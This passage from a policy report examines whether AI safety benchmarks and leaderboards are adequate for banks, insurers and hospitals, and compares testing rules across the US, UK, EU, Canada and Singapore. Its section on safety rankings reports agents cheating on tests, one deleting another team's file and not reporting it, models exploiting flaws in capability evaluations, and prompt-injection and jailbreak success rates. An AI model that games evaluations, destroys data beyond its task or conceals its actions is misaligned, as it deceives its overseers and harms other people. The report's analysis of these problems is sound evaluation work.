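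More than 100,000 questions tested models for invented facts, about 56,000 for discriminatory bias and 36,000 for unreliable performance. Only 31 questions concerned hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

The large question counts are less reassuring than they look. More than four fifths of the questions that test whether models invent facts come from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention. Only about 14,000 MMLU questions are test questions, so most of the 115,700 counted must be accompanying practice questions, which don't affect a model's score. Over 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ, and only two of the five developers whose documents the researchers reviewed, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported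 BBQ results.

The zeros also apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results on it. They also left out coding tests, some of which require a model to work independently. *Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that popular benchmarks omit some serious risks, but not that nobody tests for them.

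The study's findings on reliability should interest banks more. None of the six benchmarks systematically tested whether a model gives the same answer the next day or when the wording changes slightly. Only 11 questions tested whether a model can identify the limits of its knowledge. The study provides no count for privacy because the EU's lists of capabilities and tendencies don't include it.

### What safety rankings leave out

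AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well chat systems handle prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and unqualified advice on subjects such as money and health. MLCommons uses other models to evaluate the answers and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means low risk compared with a reference group of available models, not that the system is risk-free.

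A model's grade can depend on the language it is tested in. MLCommons rated Google's Gemma 2 9b as Good in French, one step below the Very Good that Stanford HAI lists for it in English. The model may be less safe in French, or the reference group may have done better. Either way, an insurer with French-speaking customers should look at the French grade. Three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, are missing from the French results because their providers had banned benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Buyers therefore see only the results that vendors allow, as they do when vendors withdraw weak variants from Arena.

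MLCommons has also published a draft test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. But the draft identifies the models only by number, so buyers can't use it to choose one. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the ordinary grades cover chat but not agents, for which it is developing a separate standard. Buyers therefore can't learn much from a good grade about how a model would behave with access to a bank's payment system.

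Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests, on social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and caution. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI suggests the tests may no longer distinguish between the leading models. A model with perfect scores on four tests and 0.70 on bias would get 0.94, the same as a model that scored 0.94 on all five. None of the tests measures consistency, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or how agents behave.

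Gray Swan's tracker is the only one of the three that ranks agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. An agent that behaved the same way at a bank might close difficult complaints to clear a backlog.

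These results have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is close to Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. A gap of a few percentage points is therefore weak evidence for choosing one model over another. The difference between 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

The models also rank differently from test to test. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on the cheating test, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best against prompt injection. InternetUA reports that the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The prompt-injection results matter more for an assistant that reads complaints from strangers, but a bank would need both sets of results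 for an agent that can change customers' accounts.

Gray Swan doesn't rank models by how accurately they do a bank's or hospital's tasks. The tracker has a section on bias, but the bias test that InternetUA mentions covers ideology, so it is weak evidence of whether customers of different ethnic groups get equally good service. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to the developers it ranks.

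Cheating affects capability rankings too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have completed a hard task when it hasn't. A buyer who relied on that score would overestimate the model's ability and might not learn about the cheating.

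### Do safety scores just track capability?

A high safety score may mainly reflect a model's general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MedQA, into one weighted sum. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the resulting score captured about 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. Identical rankings would give 100% and unrelated rankings about 0%.

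For comparison, the capability benchmarks agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Arena, which they counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, reached 62.1%, and MT-Bench, an 80-conversation test, reached 78.7%. The study also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could use such benchmarks to present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they call safetywashing.

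A buyer may not mind if a safety score rises with capability, because a bank benefits when a model invents fewer facts, whatever the cause. The overlap matters more when an approval committee treats a high capability score and a high safety score as two separate reasons to trust a model. A low correlation between the scores doesn't show that a safety test is good, since a badly designed test might correlate with nothing.

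The study covers models from 2024 or earlier. Newer results show that general rankings can miss large differences in safety. In November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 were four points apart on Arena. In Gray Swan's test, Gemini cheated in 62.8% of runs and Claude in 4.1%. A bank that shortlisted agents by Arena rating would have considered them almost equal.

### Do buyers shape what developers work on?

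Buyers' habits could explain the gap in testing only if enough buyers chose models by rank, developers responded by training for the rankings, and properties outside the rankings ended up worse.

There is little evidence that regulated firms choose models by rank. Some companies use rankings to make a shortlist, but other factors often matter more. Buyers' habits could still affect which safety properties get measured, because developers sell to many other customers and may overestimate how many of them look at rankings.

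Developers clearly care about their ranks. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena's voters, and all five developers in the *Bench-2-CoP* study reported MMLU results. But a high rank also impresses investors, journalists and researchers they want to hire, so this evidence doesn't show that developers chase ranks mainly to win over buyers, let alone banks and hospitals.

If developers respond to rankings, safety rankings might improve safety. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". The tracker is only days old, so it's too early to tell whether this works. On the older HELM Safety benchmark, newer models score better than models from 2023, yet no buyer in the published interviews describes choosing a model by its HELM Safety score. Models can apparently improve on a safety test without pressure from buyers, perhaps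 because of better safety training or greater general capability.

Safety properties outside the capability rankings get less public reporting, but they probably don't always get less work. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers catastrophic risks at length, though no capability ranking rewards that work and a bank is unlikely to choose a complaints assistant because it refuses to help with nerve gas. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study based on a large public competition, with researchers from the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Business customers care about prompt injection too, so commercial pressure may have contributed to that study, but it needn't have come through a leaderboard.

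The best argument that rankings do harm is that improving one property can make another worse. Stanford HAI describes an experiment on models that analyse faces, in which a technique for protecting people's data lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. A developer whose customers compare only accuracy would have good reason to avoid that technique. The experiment used image models and doesn't show that any company made this choice with a language model.

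### Cost, law and developers' priorities

Accuracy is often easier to measure than other properties, because a program can mark thousands of exam answers against a key in minutes. Measuring consistency requires repeated answers, and *Humanity's First Exam* required 24 from every model for each group of questions. Fairness is harder still, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one. Stanford HAI gives this as one reason why public evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Arena focus on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

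Bedi and colleagues' review supports this explanation. Most of the researchers whose studies it counted were not selling models, yet they measured accuracy six times as often as fairness or bias. Hospitals also test predictive models for accuracy more often than for bias, although no public leaderboard covers those models. If the same gap appears for models without public rankings, rankings can't be its only cause.

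However, Hardy and colleagues' interviews suggest that academics also chase scores to get published, so competition on accuracy could have influenced the medical studies without any buyers. That would not explain the hospitals' preference, but the difficulty of testing for bias explains it well, because a bias test needs reliable data on patients' ethnicity and enough patients in each group.

The law also influences what firms do. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 60% of organisations said the EU's data protection law (GDPR) had influenced their responsible AI practices. Only 12% reported no influence from regulation, down from 17% a year earlier. The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%) and budgets (48%), and the budget figure fits the idea that cost holds testing back. The survey covers many industries, excludes China, and asked about responsible AI in general rather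 than particular tests.

Legal duties probably explain more about firms' own tests than about public benchmarks. MMLU dates from 2020 and the EU's code of practice from 2025, so it isn't surprising that they cover different things. Benchmark developers may start testing for the EU's concerns now that it has published a list of them.

Developers' priorities best explain why weapons and loss of control get attention. These risks worry developers and governments more than they worry most buyers. Developers' priorities can also leave gaps. In the Cambridge survey of financial services, for example, AI vendors rated adversarial threats lower than regulators did.

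Cost therefore seems the best explanation for the neglect of fairness and consistency. Rankings probably explain some of the effort developers put into chat and coding. How much of that effort is due to buyers is unknown, but the share due to banks, insurers and hospitals is likely to be small.

Buyers could become more influential. Stanford HAI reports that the leading models are now so close in capability that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. A bank choosing between two equally capable models could ask both vendors for results on the same consistency test and reject one that refused. If many large customers did this, vendors would have a commercial reason to run such tests.

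Researchers could use Gray Swan's tracker to study the effect of a ranking. They could record how often models cheat over the next year and compare the trend with that of a fault nobody ranks publicly. If cheating fell much faster, the ranking might be part of the reason. To tell whether buyers caused the change, researchers would also need vendors' records of what customers asked for before signing.

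## What testing do regulators already require?

Few regulators require firms to test an AI system on their own customers or patients before using it, and the duties depend largely on what the system does. US supervisors want large banks to validate their fraud models, but their validation guidance doesn't cover an assistant that summarises complaints. New York tells insurers to test pricing models for discrimination every year, while US hospitals can mostly decide for themselves. When a supervisor wants a firm to test its own use of a system, a good rank on a public leaderboard can't replace that test.

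The duties also differ in how binding they are. Laws and regulations bind firms. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice, and if a firm ignores it, the supervisor may raise the matter at the next inspection. Supervisors also write manuals for the examiners who inspect firms. These manuals create no duties for firms, but firms read them to find out what examiners will ask.

### US banks' predictive models

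In April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a bank's fraud model but not a simple spreadsheet or a fixed set of rules.

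Validators should check whether a model's method suits the task and compare its predictions with what happened. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, this should generally happen before first use, though a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation if it has other safeguards. Vendor models also need validation, either by the bank or by an outside party, and the bank should then monitor them and document any changes it makes. A bank that buys a fraud model therefore shouldn't approve it on the vendor's accuracy figures alone.

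But the OCC describes the guidance as neither enforceable nor prescriptive, and says it won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and had already told community banks that they needn't validate their models every year. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They might act against a bank that lost heavily on loans because nobody had checked its credit model, but probably not over a few clumsy complaint summaries.

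Some older requirements are firmer. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, lets a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit-scoring system only if the system is statistically sound. A lender that buys such a system and can't yet validate it on its own borrowers may rely on the vendor's results at first, but must validate it once it has enough borrowers. If the system fails that check, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well at other banks.

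A federal rule on automated home valuations, in force since October 2025, also applies to mortgage lenders. Their controls must include testing random samples of the valuations. Both rules are narrow, and neither would cover the complaints assistant.

### US banks' generative AI

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they would ask for public comment on how banks use both, and that banks' existing governance practices should guide their controls in the meantime.

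*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, supports the exclusion because rigid use of the old guidance was slowing sensible projects, but it objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI, and the bank will have to guess which answer they want. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, so banks have some reason to doubt that guidance is optional.

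The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems. The framework has 16 components, including testing, vendor risk, human oversight and performance monitoring. According to a footnote, it applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance still covers other models.

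The framework does not require banks to test anything, since it sets no expectations or enforceable standards for them, according to the law firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do. For example, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The scope, rigor, frequency and independence of its tests may depend on how important the use is. The OCC also advises examiners that validation may need to change when a model's answers vary, its vendor keeps updating it, or the bank didn't build it. All three conditions apply to the complaints assistant.

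The OCC tells examiners that banks may classify AI by its possible consequences, its freedom to act and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible principle, but public rankings don't help banks apply it. If a bank used the same model to summarise complaints and to run an agent that pays refunds, both systems would have the same Arena rating, but the bank would need to test the refund agent far more thoroughly.

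The framework also distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. The bank might claim that its handlers are in the loop because they read every summary. But a handler who never opens the original complaint can't tell what the summary left out, so an examiner would have good reason to ask how often handlers open the original.

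Morrison Foerster also lists the suggestion that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is useful because average scores can hide dangerous answers, as the testers of Synapxe's health chatbot warned. But no rule requires it, so a bank could keep only a monthly average.

A bank could therefore have only a vendor's test report on file without automatically being in breach. Whether an examiner would accept it depends on the examiner and the use. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so it may become more specific.

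### Banks' suppliers and state examiners

Federal supervisors have also had joint guidance on outside suppliers since 2023, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. It covers each stage of a supplier relationship, from planning onward, and encourages banks to involve staff with the right expertise or hire outside help. The guidance is not specific to AI, and the Federal Reserve notes that its examples may not apply to every supplier. A bank could follow it by checking a vendor's finances, security and contract without reading any summaries the vendor's AI generates.

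The guidance may soon change. The OCC published a proposed version on 11 September 2026 and extended the comment period on 13 November, but had not issued a final version by 2 December. Banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that written expectations help them get information from vendors, so the outcome matters for those negotiations as well as for testing.

On the same day in September, the agencies issued a statement on how they supervise certain services that core providers sell to community banks. Core providers run the software that keeps a bank's accounts. If a core provider adds an AI feature, hundreds of small banks may receive the same model without choosing it. Supervisors who examined the provider directly could find a fault in that model once instead of at each bank, but they would still miss faults that depend on one bank's customers or staff.

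Most US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of banks by number, not by deposits, including many small ones (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September the agencies' umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. A small bank that buys an AI product may have only the vendor's test report, so the guide's effect will depend on whether examiners accept that report or ask what the bank itself checked.

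### US insurers

States supervise insurers in the United States, and the NAIC, the state supervisors' association, writes model documents for states to adopt. Its December 2023 bulletin on AI now applies in about half of the states. It states that existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, apply to decisions made with AI. The bulletin creates no new law, but it calls for insurers to have a written programme to manage the risks.

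The programme should include validation, testing and retesting. The NAIC suggests comparing a model's results after launch with its results during development, or with experts' judgements. An insurer should also investigate its vendors and seek contract terms that give it audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with supervisors. The insurer remains responsible for decisions made with a vendor's model, so it can use the vendor's score as supporting evidence but can't rely on it alone. Supervisors can ask for related documents during an examination.

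Insurance regulators have not all known what to ask for, so the NAIC has drafted an evaluation tool with standard questions about how much AI an insurer uses, who oversees it, which systems carry high risk and what data they use. Twelve states scheduled a pilot of the tool from March to September 2026. Insurers objected that the questions were too broad, duplicated other requests and could expose confidential information. The complaint about duplication is reasonable, since an insurer that operates in 12 states shouldn't have to describe the same model 12 times. A shared form should help with that. The tool sets no pass mark, so regulators could use it to learn that an insurer never tests for bias, but it wouldn't require the insurer to start testing. Nearly a third of health insurers don't regularly test for bias.

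The NAIC is also working on a framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers. It would have them register with supervisors and answer supervisors' questions directly. This could help a small insurer whose vendor refuses to explain a pricing model, but it would not show whether the model treats that insurer's customers fairly.

Colorado has gone further with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit or purchase records, or models that use it. A binding regulation requires life insurers to document how they test for such discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. Colorado extended the regulation to car and health insurers in 2025.

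A draft Colorado regulation from 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses, because insurers seldom collect this information. Insurers would then compare approval rates between groups, allowing for differences such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more, they would have to run further tests to find which data caused it.

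New York's insurance supervisor published guidance in July 2024 on insurers' use of AI and outside data to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Under the guidance, an insurer should test a system for discrimination before using it, at least once a year afterwards, and whenever it makes a material change. If the system disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, the insurer needs a lawful and fair explanation. It should then look for an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm to the group.

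New York suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a life insurer approves 84% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.93. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so 0.93 would be acceptable by that standard. Under Colorado's draft, however, the gap of six percentage points would trigger further tests if it was statistically significant. New York sets no threshold, so two insurers with identical results could reach different conclusions about whether the gap is large enough to count as bias.

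New York's guidance is unusually clear that an insurer can't rely solely on a vendor's claim that its system doesn't discriminate. Although it is only guidance, it explains how the supervisor interprets binding laws against discrimination, so an insurer that ignored it would be taking a legal risk. It covers only decisions about which customers to accept and how much to charge them, so an insurer could let a chatbot answer questions about claims without running any of these tests.

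### US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. This guidance comes closest to asking hospitals for local validation. It recommends that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its tool and for which patients, check whether those patients resemble their own, look for bias, and monitor the tool after launch. The guidance is voluntary and isn't an accreditation standard, so a hospital can keep its accreditation without running any tests. The two organisations also planned a voluntary certification, which would mostly attract hospitals that already follow the guidance.

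Federal rules on clinical decision software put the main duties on vendors. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, known limits, performance and any validation on outside data. From this, a hospital could at least see which patients a vendor included when calculating a tool's accuracy. The rule does not require the hospital to read the information or test the tool.

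The health department proposed in December 2025 to drop this requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. If it does, hospitals will have to get the information through their contracts. Large health systems may manage that, but it would be harder for independent hospitals, which were already less likely to test for accuracy.

A separate federal rule against discrimination applies to hospitals that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Hospitals can choose how to do this, and could review a tool's inputs instead of testing its results. The health department said the rule doesn't cover patient scheduling, so it apparently wouldn't have applied to the San Francisco tool that double-booked patients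 based on details such as ethnicity.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it displays or analyses medical information, it supports a clinician's decision, and it lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses X-rays is therefore a device, but a program that matches a patient's record with published treatment guidelines may not be. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation.

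Vendors of AI tools that count as medical devices usually have to give the FDA evidence about them before selling them, and the FDA would not accept a public leaderboard ranking instead. But a hospital that buys a cleared tool does not have to test it on its own patients. This helps explain why only about a quarter of hospitals with cleared imaging tools had tested all of them locally. Clearance may discourage local testing if a hospital believes the FDA has already established that the tool works.

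A regulator could instead loosen its control of a product in stages. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe treatments for mild acne but require a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians would review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

This would be deployment-specific testing with real patients, and the system would be given more autonomy as evidence built up. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians notice every error, but some harm, such as a bad skin reaction, would appear only after they had approved the prescription. This much evidence may be acceptable for mild acne treatments,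 but heart drugs would require many more cases.

### Rules outside the United States

UK supervisors ask more directly for tests of a bank's own use. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has had model risk principles in force since May 2024. They cover non-numerical outputs, so they can apply to generative AI. Under these principles, a bank that buys a model should make sure the vendor validated it to the bank's own standards. The bank should also validate its own use of the model and monitor the results with its own data. A public score might help with the vendor's validation, but not with the bank's own validation and monitoring.

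The principles are supervisory expectations rather than law, and they apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Many smaller banks use a standard formula instead. If the bank with the complaints assistant used that formula, the principles wouldn't formally apply to it. They don't cover insurers either.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, published a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that will cover more firms when it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and to AI models from vendors as well as those a firm builds itself. Under the guideline, firms should review and validate models in proportion to the risk.

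Singapore's central bank, which also supervises insurers, proposed guidelines in November 2025 for all financial institutions that use AI, including generative AI and agents. Under these guidelines, firms should keep a list of their AI uses, judge how much each one matters, and test and monitor them accordingly. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final. In a 2024 paper on good practice, the central bank described banks that ran their own extra tests when a vendor disclosed too little.

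The EU AI Act is binding, but it regulates particular uses. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. It does the same for AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car and home insurance or tools that only summarise complaints.

Most of the testing duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must test the system before release, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. Its data must also reflect the setting where customers will use the system. A model trained only on data from German borrowers might be unsuitable for Portuguese ones. A bank that builds its own credit model is the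 provider and must do all of this itself.

A bank that buys the model has lighter duties. It must use the system as instructed, have competent people oversee it, monitor it, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also assess how its use could affect people's fundamental rights. None of these duties clearly requires the bank to test the model on its own past loan applications before launch. The vendor's tests can therefore satisfy most of the testing requirement, but only if they concern the intended use, so a general benchmark score would not be enough.

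These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments to its digital laws move the date to 2 December 2027. Other laws, including those on data protection, discrimination and bank supervision, apply in the meantime.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Is it binding? | Whom does it cover? | Does it ask for tests of the firm's own use? | Would a vendor's or public score be enough? |
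|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative AI | Yes, through validation | No |
| Regulation B | Yes | Lenders that use age as a predictive factor in credit scoring | Yes, on their own borrowers | A vendor's validation, but only at first |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Examiners of national banks, mainly for generative AI and agents | It suggests them | No fixed standard to meet |
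| State examiners' guide | No; examiners may use it | Examiners of state-supervised banks | Depends on the examiner | Depends on the examiner |
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | No; revision proposed | Banks that use outside suppliers | Not specifically for AI | A vendor's evidence may help |
| NAIC bulletin | Guidance on binding laws | Insurers in about half of US states | Yes, in general terms | Not alone |
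| NAIC evaluation tool | Pilot | Insurers in 12 states | It asks about governance, risks and data | No pass mark |
| NAIC third-party framework | Proposed | Companies that sell data and models to insurers | No, it concerns vendors | Not applicable |
| Colorado regulation | Yes | Life, car and health insurers that use outside consumer data | Yes, for unfair discrimination | No |
| New York guidance | Guidance on binding laws | Insurers' acceptance and pricing of customers | Yes, at least yearly | No |
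| Joint Commission guidance | No | US healthcare organisations | Yes, in general terms | Not alone |
| US health-record software rule | Yes; removal proposed | Makers of certified software | No | It requires disclosure, not a score |
| US health discrimination rule | Yes | Hospitals with federal funding | Reasonable efforts, no set test | Probably not alone |
| FDA device rules | Yes | Vendors of medical devices | No | A vendor's evidence can be; a public score can't |
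| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Credit scoring; life and health insurance | Yes for providers; buyers mainly monitor | A vendor's tests can cover much of it; a public score can't |
| UK model-risk principles | No, but supervisors expect compliance | Banks that use their own capital models | Yes, including bought models | No |
| Canadian guideline | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Yes, in proportion to risk | Not alone |
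| Singapore guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Yes, in proportion to risk | Not alone |

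## Should regulators require testing in each deployment?

Regulators should require a local test wherever an AI system's mistakes could seriously harm customers or patients, but they should not apply a single standard to every deployment. Some small hospitals would have too few patients to meet it, and bank staff would have to spend time testing tools that only draft internal emails. Almost any firm could run a short check on 100 of its own cases, which would expose the worst systems.

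No published study appears to compare firms that must test models in each deployment with similar firms that don't have to. The argument therefore depends on how models perform when used at a new site, which medical researchers have studied closely, and on what a firm gains or loses by testing.

### Why results from elsewhere are not enough

External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the dataset its developers used. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning models in which most did worse on outside data. In almost a quarter of the studies, the drop was more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn an area under the curve of 0.85 into less than 0.75. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, explain that one good result proves little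 because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, conclude that each hospital should test a model itself before using it and keep testing it afterwards. They are most worried about models whose inputs reflect how a hospital organises care. They argue that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

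Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the model's scores for current patients without acting on them, and later compares the scores with what happened. The hospital can use these data to adjust the model before launch. It repeats the test at intervals afterwards. Local tests can also show how staff respond, since one ward may call a doctor after an alert that another ward ignores.

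This two-page opinion article about predictive models has no new data and recommends a practice without asking for a law. Its title also goes too far, because a hospital with ten candidate products can't test them all, and results from other hospitals help it discard the poor ones. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. Hospitals can follow both pieces of advice by using outside results to choose candidates and local results to decide whether to go live.

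*From bedside to bench* also warns that validation after launch has its own problems. One is that a useful model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If nurses act on the alerts and prevent 15 of these illnesses, the records will show only 25 correct alerts, and the model will look less accurate than it was. Silent mode avoids this problem, which is a good reason to test before launch even if the hospital plans to monitor the model closely.

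Researchers have less evidence on how generative AI's performance varies between banks, but the same reasoning applies. The fictional bank could run its complaints assistant in silent mode for a month while handlers write their own summaries. Reading the vendor's documents is a poor substitute. After contact with about 140 firms in 2025, the UK's FCA reported that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

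### Who bears the cost of a skipped test?

Firms would test enough without a legal duty if they paid for all the harm their systems caused, but they usually don't. Suppose the complaints assistant writes 20 seriously faulty summaries a month, and each costs a customer $250. Customers lose $60,000 a year. If only one in six notices and gets compensation, the bank pays $10,000. A test that would have found the fault costs $30,000, so the bank saves $20,000 in the first year by skipping it, while its customers lose $50,000 even after compensation.

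Lawsuits narrow this gap. American Banker's opinion article on the April model-risk guidance reports that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI, while vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at 12 months of fees. Since 1 January, liability insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general policies. A bank's lawyers might therefore insist on a test that no supervisor requires. But a customer whose complaint the bank rejected may never learn that AI summarised it, and so may not sue.

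### How many cases does a test need?

The answer depends on how precise the result must be. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a firm needs about this many randomly chosen cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 cases (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004). A mid-sized bank receives that many complaints in a week. A hospital that wants the same precision for each of eight patient groups needs about 3,650 cases. With 3,000 admissions a year, it would take almost 15 months to collect them.

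Even that assumes eight groups of equal size. If one group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital would need about 23,000 admissions, or more than seven years, to see 460 patients from that group. Rare conditions cause the same difficulty. A hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis to check, within five percentage points, whether a model catches 60% of cases. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, that takes 18,500 admissions, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then.

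A regulator that demanded this precision would in effect ban small hospitals from using AI, or push them into reporting numbers that mean little. But a less precise test can still be useful. For example, a test might fail any tool that makes more than ten serious errors in 100 cases. A tool that makes serious errors in 20% of cases would fail about 99% of the time, and one that makes them in 5% of cases would fail only about 1% of the time. The test is bad at judging tools in between, since one with an error rate of 10% would pass 58% of the time.

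Testing 100 cases can reveal that a product doesn't work at a particular hospital, but it can't show that the product is safe. If even a 5% error rate would be unacceptable, the firm needs a larger sample or a person who checks every output against the original records. No small hospital has enough cases to measure fairness between small groups on its own, so that requires data pooled from several hospitals.

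### Objections and replies

Testing costs money, mostly in staff time. If two people each spend ten minutes grading a case, 460 cases take about 153 hours. That is a small expense for one important system, but a hospital with 30 AI tools would need 4,600 hours, or more than two people's full-time work for a year. Checking 100 cases for each of the 30 tools would still take 1,000 hours. This is a good reason not to require the same testing for every tool, but a weak reason not to test, say, the five that could hurt somebody.

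Small firms often have only one AI specialist, and expertise is harder to buy than staff time. But most of the work in testing is grading, which experienced claims handlers and nurses can do. They need help choosing the test cases and setting the limits on acceptable error. A regulator could publish a template that covers both, so that even a community bank could run a decent test without a statistician.

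The complaint that testing in each deployment duplicates work is reasonable for properties that stay the same from firm to firm, such as a model's resistance to published attacks. Firms should share test results for those properties and test only what differs in their own deployments.

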